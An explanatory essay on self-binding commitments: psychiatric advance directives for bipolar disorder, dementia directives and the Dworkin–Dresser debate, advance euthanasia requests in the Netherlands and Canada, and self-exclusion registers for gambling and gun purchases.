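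People writing a directive in Washington must decide whether they will be able to revoke it after losing capacity. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Refusal of admission to inpatient treatment*, if someone gave up that right and consented to admission in advance but then refuses at the hospital, a qualified clinician on the staff must evaluate them before admitting them. The statute still classes the admission as "voluntary" because the person consented earlier. *The Choice to Limit Choice*, a law review note, recommends the statute as a model for other states. Gergel and Owen, however, think its definition of capacity focuses too much on intellectual understanding to suit mania, which tends to impair appreciation.

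"Binding" can also mean that doctors must obey a refusal of treatment made in a directive. In Germany, a court may have a dangerous patient detained, but doctors must still respect a valid advance refusal of a particular treatment. Such a law would protect someone who dreads a drug, but it would not get P into hospital earlier.

### Fewer compulsory admissions with ordinary directives

The best evidence that a directive changes what happens to patients comes from a French randomized trial of ordinary directives. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) studied 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been hospitalized involuntarily in the past year. The researchers gave 196 of them a directive form and offered them help from a peer worker, someone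 who has experienced mental distress and psychiatric care and is trained to support others. The other 198 received their usual care, but were also told about directives and were free to write one.

Over the next twelve months, 53 people in the peer-worker group (27.0%) had a compulsory admission, compared with 79 in the other group (39.9%). The true difference could plausibly be from 4 to 22 percentage points. The French result is consistent with an earlier pooled analysis of five trials of similar documents, which found that they reduced the risk of compulsory admission by about a quarter.

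The directives seem to have worked mainly by making people more willing to go to hospital. 70 people in the peer-worker group and 79 in the comparison group went into hospital at least once, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 17 of the 70 went in only voluntarily, while all 79 people admitted from the comparison group had at least one compulsory admission.

It is less clear how much the directive itself contributed. Only 107 of the 196 people completed one, and 29 used one in a crisis. The conversations with peer workers may have mattered as much as the directive, but the trial can't separate their effects because nobody received a peer worker's support without also being offered a directive.

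It also provides little evidence about self-binding, because its measure of success would count against a directive like P's. If his directive worked, he might have more compulsory admissions, or at least earlier ones, but keep his car and his furniture. A fair trial would have to measure such losses, along with how long patients spent in hospital and whether they approved afterward. No such trial of self-binding directives appears to exist.

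### What people say about self-binding

Most evidence on self-binding directives is about what people think of them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

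The researchers then analyzed the reasons that 565 of these people gave. Among the 463 supporters, 411 said illness distorts thinking, while only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. Among the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date, and 26 said their thinking during an episode was still valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and did not want a psychiatrist to stop it.

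The 77% probably overstates support for compulsory treatment. The survey's response rate was only 5.6%, and its question began with the claim that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. Respondents were asked whether a person's care plan should be respected even if that person no longer agreed with it, but the question didn't mention detention or forced medication. Many supporters did know what compulsory treatment is like, though. Among respondents who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents.

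Scholars are divided over self-binding directives. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 academic articles. The most common argument for the directives, found in 38 articles, was that they promote patients' autonomy. The most common argument against them, found in 26, was that they diminish it. The reviewers counted an argument even if an article merely reported it, so these figures don't show how many scholars hold each view. Only seven of the articles included empirical evidence.

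Few patients have a self-binding directive even in the Netherlands, which ought to be the best place to find such evidence. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients with a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). Many said the directives allowed earlier treatment and gave patients more control. A psychologist described a patient who had asked for medication as soon as possible because delays had doubled the time she needed to recover. The policy expert said that merely having a directive had been enough for some people to continue treatment outside hospital.

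The evidence shows that many patients want a self-binding directive, which is a good reason to test these directives properly. Ruhr University Bochum (2023), whose researchers took part in much of this research, was too confident when it announced that the benefits "clearly outweigh the risks". Nobody has compared similar patients with and without a directive, and the Dutch patients came to the study through professionals who worked with directives. The same few researchers also wrote most of the studies.

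### Overruling a refusal

Critics object that a self-binding directive takes away a person's freedom when they are trying to use it. Some compare it to a contract to sell oneself into slavery, which Mill thought should be void because the seller gives up the freedom that would justify honoring it.

The usual reply is that autonomy can mean either being free to do what one wants now or being able to live by one's own long-term plans. Detaining Jessica reduced the first kind and, by her own account, served the second. The comparison with slavery is also weak if the directive takes effect only when she lacks capacity and she can cancel it whenever she has capacity. This reply depends on her having chosen to give her long-term plans priority. Someone who values mania may choose otherwise, so hospitals should never make a directive a condition of care. The wider question of whether an earlier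 wish should have any authority over a later self also arises in dementia.

A second objection is that clinicians may misjudge capacity, either when the person signs or when the crisis comes. A mistake at signing is easier to avoid, since most people with bipolar disorder recover their capacity between episodes and signing is not urgent. Jessica's team could delay signing until they were confident she had capacity.

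There is less time to assess capacity in a crisis. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted with mania had impaired capacity, and note that assessors agree well when they use a structured method. The share was only 62% in the smaller study described earlier, so a diagnosis of mania cannot replace an assessment. The people in both studies were also already in hospital, whereas P wants help before he is that ill.

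### Pressure to sign

A psychiatrist who suggests a self-binding directive may also have the power to detain the patient, so the patient might sign to seem cooperative. Relatives can apply pressure too. One respondent to the Bipolar UK survey described "very controlling" relatives and was afraid of being bound to a plan forever. Only four people in the survey mentioned the danger of undue influence, but people under pressure may not notice it or want to report it.

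Supporters of Ulysses contracts disagree about who should help draft them. In the Dutch interviews, a psychologist described a woman with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. The psychologist thought the partner and the professionals should check each other's influence on her directive. Gergel and Owen would rather give relatives no formal role, because relatives may push for treatment and a manic patient may turn against them. They prefer that the patient and clinician work together, and accept that some risk of pressure will always remain.

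This leaves too much to the clinician. An independent facilitator, like the one who helped Jessica, can talk to the patient and has no say in a later detention. The Dutch rule that an outside expert must certify the patient's capacity adds another check. Neither would protect a patient who is afraid to disagree with a partner at home, so the facilitator should see the patient alone at least once.

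### Directives that nobody reads

At least 13 health professionals dealt with Jessica on her way to compulsory admission. Her records contained an alert about her directive, but only two used it. Both were psychiatrists who had worked in a team with members of the research project. Without them, her preparation might have made no difference.

Dutch patients and professionals told van Melle and colleagues of similar failures. One patient had asked in her directive for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that she had one. Another patient's sister called to warn that things were going badly. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and found nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

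Ignoring a directive can itself do harm, because patients who trusted the plan may lose faith in the people who ignored it. Gergel and Owen therefore want clinicians to be accountable for not invoking or following a directive. That seems fair if the directive was available and the request was feasible, but some requests are not. One Dutch patient asked to be given a drug for the side effects of antipsychotics instead of an antipsychotic, and was bitter when doctors refused. Someone should have explained when he wrote the request that the drug could not replace an antipsychotic.

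Few people write directives. In the Dutch interviews, patients and professionals often blamed professionals' lack of knowledge about directives, which makes them unlikely to suggest one. One patient said that psychiatrists complain about the work involved. In Jessica's project, a directive took on average 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes in a meeting with a clinician. That is a lot for a busy clinic, though little compared with a hospital stay. Help also makes people much more likely to finish. In the French trial, 54.6% of those offered a peer worker completed an ordinary directive, compared with 7.1% of the others.

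The main problem in the Netherlands is that a patient's illness can worsen before a court authorizes treatment, and more help would not solve this. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed treatment at once, but authorization did not arrive within the expected three days. Some of the researchers propose that the psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts should apply together, and that a judge should hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. This would keep an independent check while letting the directive take effect soon enough to be useful.

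### Becoming ill but still able to decide

Gergel and Owen think a self-binding directive should bind only when the person has lost capacity. If a patient began to show the warning signs listed in his directive, his team would first offer him the treatment he had chosen. If he refused, they would assess his capacity immediately, using the signs and his history as evidence. They could treat him compulsorily only if he lacked capacity; otherwise, he could refuse treatment and even cancel the directive.

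P asked to be admitted even if he still seemed to have some control, but an assessor who finds that he has capacity must leave him at home, even though strangers might empty his flat again a week later. Gergel and Owen reply that an assessor who knows his history will recognize the loss of capacity sooner. P may describe mania accurately and still be unable to believe that he is manic, and an assessor who doesn't know him and hears only the description could easily miss this.

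That is plausible, but some of P's signs are things that healthy people do. They include talking fast, going traveling and discussing philosophical questions. Suppose that over ten years he has ten manic episodes and shows enough of his signs at the start of nine. He also shows them on twenty occasions when he is well. If the signs alone were enough, doctors would admit him 29 times, and 20 of those admissions would be mistakes. Now suppose that an assessor finds him to lack capacity at the start of seven of the nine episodes and, wrongly, on one of the twenty other occasions. Doctors would then admit him eight times, with one mistake, but three episodes would begin without early admission instead of one. (All these numbers are invented.)

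Some writers would accept more mistaken admissions to catch the illness earlier. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes the contracts as usually meant to apply while the patient is most likely still competent. Under the first Dutch law, one woman's directive authorized six weeks of compulsory care if she showed any two of eight signs, which included buying presents and inviting people to dinner. Gergel and Owen object that these signs could describe someone merely in a generous mood. Gloeckler and colleagues read the current Dutch law as implying a loss of capacity, though it does not explicitly require a formal assessment. In Washington, people can choose criteria that do not depend on losing capacity.

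Binding people only after they lose capacity is the safer rule, because it lets a person who is well on the day go home. It also fits what most respondents to the Bipolar UK survey seemed to want, since their main reason for accepting self-binding was that illness had taken away their ability to decide. But the rule disadvantages people like P, who may still have capacity in the first days of an episode but are about to lose it.

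Without forcing him, his team can use those days to remind him of what he wrote, see him more often and repeat the assessment as soon as his condition changes. P says that he often half knows when he is becoming unwell, even if he won't admit it, and that a request from him for an appointment probably means he needs one.

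## When an earlier wish and a later wish conflict

Almost a year after her detention, Jessica was well enough to judge the plan that had led to it. A person with advanced dementia will never be well enough to do the same. If she once asked not to be kept alive with dementia and now seems to enjoy her life, the people deciding for her can't wait for her to recover and tell them whether to follow her earlier request.

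Philosophers usually discuss this problem through the case of Margo, retold in *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022). Andrew Firlik was a medical student when he met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order and didn't appear to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin of earlier sections) then imagined that years before, when she was fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, and a week of antibiotics would cure it.

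### Dworkin's case for the earlier wish

Dworkin defends precedent autonomy, the claim that a person's earlier competent wishes should govern after they lose capacity. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argues that autonomy matters because it allows people to shape their lives by their own values, to "lead our own lives rather than being led along them". He rejects the view that people's choices deserve respect because they usually know their own interests best. People also respect the choices of smokers who wish they didn't smoke, and of a patient who turns down treatment so that somebody else can have it, though none of them think they are doing what is best for themselves. The view he rejects would give Margo's document little weight, because she had never lived with dementia when she signed it.

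The ability to do this is broader than the decision-making capacity that doctors test. A woman with mild dementia may be unable to manage her investments but still make choices that fit a stable character, and Dworkin would respect those choices. He thinks people with serious dementia have lost this ability altogether. Others must still look after Margo's interests, but on his view she last exercised her autonomy when she signed the document.

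Dworkin argues that a later wish doesn't always cancel an earlier one. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions that applies even if he later asks for one. After an accident, the man is clear-headed and begs for blood because he finds that he wants to live. Dworkin would give it to him, even if he were sure to be appalled the next day. In a second version, the accident has also deranged the man, and he demands blood. If he lives, he will recover his mind and think the transfusion was worse than dying. Dworkin believes that giving him blood would then violate his autonomy. Since the man wants the blood and would later regret it in both versions, the difference must be that only the clear-headed man is able to revoke his earlier refusal.

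Margo has not changed her mind in that way either, so Dworkin thinks her doctors should withhold the antibiotics. He accepts that this is harsh, since the same reasoning would apply even if she pleaded to live. He writes that people might be unable to refuse her, but that giving in would go against her autonomy.

Dworkin reaches the same answer by considering Margo's welfare. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, he distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who cares about preserving his wooden boat. Looking after the boat for his sake makes sense even after he has died and can't enjoy it. Dworkin thinks Margo likewise still has an interest in not ending her life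 with dementia, even though she has forgotten that interest, and that it matters more than her pleasures.

The example of the deranged Witness supports this argument less than it appears to. He will recover, learn what the doctors did and have to live with it, so he is more like P in a manic episode than like Margo. Dworkin treats the man's future horror only as confirmation that he never changed his mind. But readers who agree with the verdict may do so mainly because the man will be horrified when he recovers, and Margo will never recover. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* rejects precedent autonomy more directly, arguing that respecting autonomy requires honoring only the desires a patient still has.

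### Dresser's case for present interests

The law professor Rebecca Dresser would give Margo the antibiotics. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, Dresser (1986) argues that people who decide for a patient without capacity should consider the patient's current interests. On this view, Margo can't value having made a choice she no longer remembers, so following it would give her nothing and end a life she enjoys.

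Dresser's view can also support stopping treatment, such as when a patient who once demanded every possible treatment now finds it unbearable. In *In re Conroy* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that doctors should keep such a patient alive, even in severe pain, if the patient had earlier asked for this. Dresser thinks the court was wrong to give past preferences priority so easily.

Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, also doubts that people can predict how they will feel, citing psychological research showing that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury will reduce their well-being. Many adapt, and some people with dementia go on enjoying life for years. She therefore wants anyone who writes a directive to learn about the experiences of people living with dementia.

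This objection is strong if Margo signed the document because she expected to be miserable. It is much weaker if she wrote that she might well be happy and still didn't want her life to end that way. A doctor or lawyer who helps someone write such a directive should ask which they mean, because it may be impossible to find out later.

Dresser's argument about welfare is stronger than Dworkin's. Jennifer Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, also disputes Dworkin's claim that an early death would be best for someone like Margo. According to Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, Hawkins holds that something can be good for a person only if it improves her experience at the time or she would then view it positively. Dying of pneumonia would meet neither condition for Margo. A boat can be worth preserving for a dead sailor's sake, but the sailor, unlike Margo, has no present life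 to lose. Dworkin may still be right that Margo's earlier choice has some authority, but he is wrong to think that following it would deprive her of nothing that matters.

Dworkin and Dresser agree that relatives' guesses are a poor substitute for a decision the patient actually made. In *In re Spring* (1980), a Massachusetts court allowed the family of a 78-year-old man with dementia to stop the dialysis that kept him alive. His wife and son said he would have wanted this, but the court had no clear evidence of his earlier wishes. He had sometimes physically resisted the dialysis, yet his nurses reportedly heard him say he wanted to live. Dworkin thinks precedent autonomy requires a decision that the person made about such a situation, and most people with dementia have never made one.

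### Whether Margo is still the same person

Dresser's more radical argument is that the woman who signed the document may no longer exist. It draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who holds that identity over time is a matter of degree and depends on how strongly memories, intentions, beliefs and desires connect a person's earlier and later selves. If few of these connections remain, the woman who signed has little more right than a stranger to decide what happens to Margo.

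One of Parfit's own examples shows how hard it is to draw practical conclusions from this. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever loses his ideals, and asks her to regard the man who then wants the land back as somebody else. Parfit suggests that the wife could reasonably think her middle-aged husband can't release her from the promise, because she made it to a young man who no longer exists. Dresser replies that one could equally ask why a promise to that young man should bind her against the wishes of the husband she has now.

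Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and admits that many of his conclusions would fail if it didn't. But the objection that Margo has become a new person has consequences few people would accept. Her savings would belong to someone who no longer exists, and any husband she had would be a widower.

Courts have used a similar idea to release competent people from earlier commitments. Matsumura (2014), in *Binding Future Selves*, discusses *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a dispute over frozen embryos. A husband had signed forms giving his wife the embryos if they separated, but he objected when they divorced. The Massachusetts court found no binding agreement, and added that it would not have enforced one that made him a parent against his will. Matsumura argues that a change of mind doesn't explain why the later choice should override the earlier one, since both were about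 having children. Irreversibility doesn't settle the case either, because the husband could not undo becoming a father and the wife could not recover destroyed embryos.

Other philosophers accept that Margo is the same individual but think the tie between her two selves is weak. Jeff McMahan argues that people have less reason to care about a future self the less it is connected to them psychologically. He still sides with the earlier Margo if the later one is no longer a person, though the weak connection might seem to favor the later one, because the earlier Margo's interests belong to a longer, more unified and rational part of the life. Buchanan and Brock reach a similar result even if the two are different individuals. If the later one is no longer a person, they think the earlier one has something like a property right over her, much as people have a say over their own corpses. Unlike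 a corpse, though, the later Margo can enjoy painting. Theories of identity can weaken or support Margo's document, depending on what other claims are added to them, so they do little to decide the case.

### What a person with dementia can still value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) takes a position between Dworkin and Dresser. She accepts most of Dworkin's reasoning but disputes his claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She thinks he fails to distinguish the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to arrange a visit from her son but still care deeply about her family. If she once valued independence above everything else and asked not to be kept alive without it, Jaworska would let the woman's present attachment to her family override that request.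 Jaworska thinks caregivers should help her act on what she values now.

Valuing something is more than wanting it. According to Carter, Jaworska looks for three signs: the person thinks she is right to care about the thing, her self-respect is tied to it, and it matters to her apart from how it makes her feel. Firlik's description mostly shows that Margo enjoys painting. To find out whether she values it, someone would have to see, for example, whether a careless picture embarrasses her, or whether she wants a friend to have one of her pictures even if she will never see it again. This argument supports giving her the antibiotics only if she values painting, not if she just enjoys it.

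Carter suggests Dworkin could reply that Margo's values aren't genuinely hers, because dementia alters the mind as a powerful hallucinogen does. Someone who announces new values under such a drug would not want others to hold him to them afterwards. Carter thinks this reply requires too much coherence in a life, since illness, bad luck and new experiences also change what people without dementia care about. Carter would overrule the directive if a painless treatment would save someone as content as Margo.

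Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a further argument, which covers people who can no longer value anything. She compares what each self stands to lose. A few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas the later self would lose her life altogether. This is probably the best reason to treat Margo's pneumonia. It gives her earlier wish some weight without letting it override a strong present interest. By the same reasoning, the document should count for much more if she were frightened and distressed most of the day, because she would then have less to lose by dying.

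### How the law treats resistance

Margo uses her document to refuse treatment. Someone who makes an advance request for euthanasia goes further, asking a doctor to end her life after she has lost capacity. Many assisted dying laws don't allow this. According to *A Comprehensive Descriptive Matrix for the Restrictiveness of International Assisted Dying Programs*, none of the Australian laws accepts such requests, although the Australian Capital Territory will review its ban after three years. Austria requires capacity only when patients receive the information and make the written directive, but they must take the drug themselves.

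The best-known test of the Dutch law began in 2016, when a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a home for people with dementia, but a later version seemed to leave the timing to her. In the nursing home, she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said it was too soon. The doctor concluded that the woman no longer understood the question, and put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman tried to get up while the doctor was injecting the lethal drugs, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

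A review committee found that the doctor had not acted with due care, and prosecutors brought charges. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court left the acquittal in place and overturned a disciplinary sanction. It held that a doctor may act on a written request from someone whose advanced dementia prevents her from expressing a will, as long as she is suffering unbearably and the other legal conditions are met. The doctor may interpret an unclear document in light of what else is known about the person's intentions, and need not ask her to confirm it. The doctor must also watch for words or behavior suggesting the request no longer fits her situation. If she is likely to become agitated, the doctor may sedate her first.

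Canada treats resistance differently. Since March 2021, a patient whose death is reasonably foreseeable, and whom clinicians have already found eligible for an assisted death, can waive the final consent that the law otherwise requires just before the drugs are given. The patient and the clinician agree in writing on a date. If the patient has lost capacity by then, the clinician may go ahead unless the patient shows refusal or resistance by "words, sounds or gestures", which also ends the waiver. Involuntary reactions to being touched don't count, so the clinician still has to judge whether a movement is a refusal.

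Since October 2024, Quebec has accepted advance requests for assisted death from people with an illness that will take away their capacity to consent, such as Alzheimer's disease. The person describes the symptoms that should lead to the assisted death. Canada's federal criminal law has not changed to permit this, but Quebec has told its prosecutors not to charge doctors who follow the provincial rules.

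| Arrangement | When others may act on it | If the person resists without capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's waiver of final consent | On the agreed date, if capacity is gone | The clinician must stop, and the waiver lapses |
| Quebec's advance request | The person has the symptoms she described and appears to be suffering unbearably | The clinician must respect a refusal |
| Dutch written request | The person is suffering unbearably | The doctor decides what the resistance means |
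| Belgian advance declaration | The person is irreversibly unconscious | She is unable to resist |
| Dutch self-binding psychiatric directive | The person shows the signs she listed, and a judge agrees | Admission can still go ahead |

None of these euthanasia laws would let a doctor end Margo's life while she is content. The Dutch and Quebec laws require that the patient be suffering at the time, so in practice they combine Dworkin's respect for the earlier decision with Dresser's concern for the present patient. Some American laws on refusing treatment have long protected people like her too. Dresser noted in 1986 that many let patients revoke a living will regardless of their mental state.

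### Whether the person can decide again

A psychiatric directive binds P to treatment, but he can decide again afterwards. Once the mania has passed, he can leave the hospital, complain about his doctors and revoke the directive. His doctors can also learn from him, as Jessica's did when she asked for the police to attend only if necessary. Once a doctor has carried out an advance request for death, the person can't correct anything or tell anyone that the doctor misread what she wrote.

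This difference justifies different release rules. If any objection released P, his directive would be useless, because he expects to object. He should instead be released when he regains capacity. A person facing a lethal injection should be able to stop it by refusing, even if she lacks capacity. Her refusal may not be an autonomous decision in Dworkin's sense, but it is evidence that she is frightened or wants to go on living, and a doctor who is wrong to ignore it can't undo the mistake.

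Suppose a woman pushes the needle away, and her doctor is 80% sure that this is a reflex and that she would still want to die. Going ahead would be a mistake in one such case out of five, and stopping would be a mistake in the rest. Going ahead therefore does less expected harm only if a mistaken death is less than four times as bad as leaving her to suffer. If it is ten times as bad, the doctor should stop unless the chance of a reflex is above 91% (10 ÷ 11), and few doctors could be that sure about an arm movement.

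The rule also has to cover whether the team can try again after she resists. Suppose, for illustration, that she resists on four days out of five. A team that tries every day for a week would have a 79% chance of finding a day when she doesn't (1 − 0.8⁷), and her calm on that day would mean very little. The Canadian rule avoids this by ending the waiver at the first refusal, though it may leave someone suffering because of one bad morning. A compromise would be to allow a second attempt only after an independent doctor has observed her for some weeks and found that she is still suffering and doesn't regularly resist care.

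A right to refuse euthanasia also gives a person little protection if the doctor secretly sedates her first. The Dutch Supreme Court had a humane reason to allow sedation, since a needle may terrify a confused patient. But once she has been sedated through her coffee, she can no longer show what she wants. The doctor could offer the sedative openly and treat a refusal to drink it as a refusal of euthanasia.

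### Where the distinction fails

Forced treatment can do lasting harm too. P will be able to choose again after a compulsory admission, but he can't undo being held down and injected, and the experience may put him off asking for help next time. People also don't always want their ability to choose preserved. The deranged Jehovah's Witness would be alive and competent after the transfusion, and would think his doctors had done something worse than letting him die. For these reasons, a psychiatric directive should bind a person only to treatment they accepted in advance, and their team should use as little force as possible.

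Dementia raises the opposite difficulty. Stopping a lethal injection keeps the woman alive, but she will not regain the capacity to decide, so only her doctors and family can reconsider. If she is in constant distress that nobody can relieve, setting her request aside may condemn her to years of what she was trying to avoid, and those years cannot be undone either. A stop rule is therefore much easier to defend when she is content than when her written wish and her present suffering both favor death. Her team must at least try to relieve the suffering by other means.

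An advance instruction to withhold food until death raises the same conflict over a longer period. Paul Menzel and Colette Chandler-Cramer have proposed letting people refuse ordinary food and water in advance, in case they develop severe dementia. *Toward a Humane Death with Dementia* describes this as both appealing and unsettling, because the burden may fall on a frail patient who can't understand why nobody brings her meals any more. A request for food should end the arrangement, for the same reason that pushing away the needle should stop an injection.

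A less visible effect of strict limits on advance requests is that some people die sooner than they would like. Pierson (2026), in *The Ethics Of Choosing To Die In An Age Of Alzheimer's Disease*, imagines a 65-year-old American social worker who has cared for people in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease and doesn't want to reach them. When he develops the disease himself, his only realistic lawful option is to stop eating and drinking while he can still decide to. He can no longer read or follow conversations, but he can still set goals and pursue them. His doctors warn him that he may soon be unable to carry out his plan, so he begins, and dies about eleven days later. An advance request might have given him more time, but only if he trusted his doctors to act on it and not to abandon it because of a reflex.

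## Self-exclusion and commitment contracts among people with full capacity

P, Jessica and the social worker with Alzheimer's disease all planned for a time when they would be unable to decide. Other people bind themselves even though they expect to keep their capacity. Suppose a man gambles away his rent money on Saturday and bars himself from online betting sites on Sunday. The following Friday, he wants to bet $20 on a match. He knows the odds, remembers what he lost and can explain why he wants to bet, so he would pass any ordinary test of capacity.

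Holding the gambler to Sunday's choice is harder to justify than detaining Jessica was. Gergel and Owen would let a patient cancel a directive whenever she has capacity, and under that rule the gambler could return to the betting site at once. Ronald Dworkin's reasoning also supports following Friday's wish, since Dworkin would give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who takes back his refusal while clear-headed. Courts do hold competent people to contracts they regret, but usually because someone else is counting on the promise, whereas the gambler made his mainly for his own sake.

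The best defense of refusing to lift a self-exclusion block on request is that always obeying a person's latest wish would also deprive him of an option. On Sunday he wants a block that will still be there on Friday, and he can't have one if whoever runs it must lift it when he asks. The block is also a much smaller burden on him than detention is on a psychiatric patient.

### Elster's analysis and his doubts

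*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, is the best-known modern analysis of self-binding, which he also calls precommitment. On his account, people bind themselves when they change something in the outside world now to make it more likely that they will carry out a particular decision later. Giving the car keys to the host therefore counts, but resolving to drink less doesn't. People can bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or adding a delay before they can take it.

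Elster later became more skeptical. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he doubted that a nation binds itself with a constitution as a person does with a promise, because the people who write constitutions are mostly binding others. He also warned that a tight constraint can do harm in an unforeseen emergency. His *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) examines the traditional claim that people bind themselves while calm to prevent decisions they would make in the heat of the moment. That claim may not hold for the gambler, who could be in a panic on Sunday and calm by Friday.

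In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew have been warned about the song, but the staff of a gambling register have no such warning about a caller who asks to be released. Most registers release people on a set date, or some time after they ask, without trying to judge them.

### Gambling self-exclusion

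Gamstop is Britain's self-exclusion register for online gambling, and licensed companies must keep out anyone on it. People can exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years. Since December 2024 they have also been able to choose five years with automatic renewal, which they can switch off only in the last six months of the term, according to Gamstop's *Can I self exclude for more than five years*.

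Nobody can end a Gamstop exclusion before its term expires. Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired How do I remove it* explains that the block then stays in place for another seven years unless the person signs in, requests a code and telephones. Someone who chose a single five-year term on January 1, 2027 could leave from January 2032, but if they did nothing the block would last until January 2039. The telephone line is open from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m., so nobody can end a block overnight. Extending a block is much easier, because users can add a longer period at any time (*How do I add another exclusion*).

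Sweden's register, Spelpaus, offers fixed terms of one, three or six months, and an unlimited exclusion that people can end after twelve months. They can't cancel a period once it has begun, but they can prolong it. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* reports that close to 80,000 people were self-excluded in September 2022, and that two-thirds of them had chosen the unlimited kind. It is hard to tell whether they liked having no end date or just wanted more than six months.

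Self-exclusion registers are popular, but people get around them. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a program that let people exclude themselves from several venues at once. About a third of them later gambled at one of those venues. Those who stayed away did so mainly because they feared the embarrassment of being caught, although staff often seem to miss people who break an exclusion.

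A gambling site can check the self-exclusion register at every login, which is more reliable than expecting a doorman to remember who is excluded. But people can still gamble on sites that don't belong to the scheme. In *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, Håkansson and Komzia (2023) surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year, 9% of whom had excluded themselves. They note that earlier research found many people breaching their exclusion, typically on services outside the country's system.

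Exclusion may still help people who breach it, since someone who has to look for a foreign site may gamble less often. In another study in the review, people had fewer symptoms of problem gambling six months after excluding themselves, and the one in five who had tried to breach the exclusion improved less. But people tend to exclude themselves when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway. Those who tried to breach the exclusion may also have had more serious problems from the start.

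### Lists that bar people from buying a gun

In June 2018 Donna Nathan, a 67-year-old woman with bipolar disorder, bought a revolver and killed herself. She had voluntarily entered psychiatric hospitals three times that year. Fredrick Vars, a law professor at the University of Alabama, had proposed letting people like her add their own names to the background check system, so that a gun shop would turn them away. A Washington law allowing this took effect in 2019. Utah and Virginia followed in 2021, Delaware in 2024 and Colorado in 2025.

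The release rules vary. The table draws on the Washington State Legislature's *Voluntary waiver of firearm rights*, the Utah Department of Public Safety's *Voluntary Temporary Firearms Restriction* (2023), the Code of Virginia's *Voluntary enrollment and removal* (2020), the Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute 1 for House Bill 342* (2024) and the Colorado General Assembly's *Voluntary Do-Not-Sell Firearms Waiver* (2025).

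| State | When a person may first ask to leave | When the ban ends after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | After 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Utah, 180-day list | After 30 days | 3 business days later |
| Utah, indefinite list | After 90 days | 3 business days later |
| Virginia | At any time | At least 21 days later |
| Delaware | After 30 days | At least 30 days later |
| Colorado | At any time | 30 days after the state accepts the request |

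A minimum stay and a delay after a removal request protect people at different times. Suppose a woman joins Washington's list and becomes suicidal a year later. The seven-day minimum has long passed, and the police may remove her name the same afternoon she asks, though they have up to seven days. In Virginia she would have to wait at least three weeks. For someone whose depression comes and goes over years, the delay after the request matters far more than the minimum stay. The sponsor of a similar Maryland bill, which did not become law, described the arrangement as "a mandatory waiting period for yourself", according to Route Fifty's *To Prevent Gun Suicide, States Consider Allowing People to Deny Themselves* (2023).

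Washington and Colorado also let people name a relative, clinician or friend for the state to contact if they try to buy a gun or ask to leave the list. The contact can't block either step but can call them the same day.

The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, found that only 132 people had used the gun lists in Washington, Utah and Virginia by October 2024, and 13 of them had later left. The other 119 stayed on, which is mildly encouraging, though some may have forgotten they had signed up. These numbers are too small for researchers to realistically measure an effect on suicide. By contrast, *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* reports that the country's gambling register recorded 303,876 exclusions in 2024, and that gamblers had requested 96.8% of them themselves.

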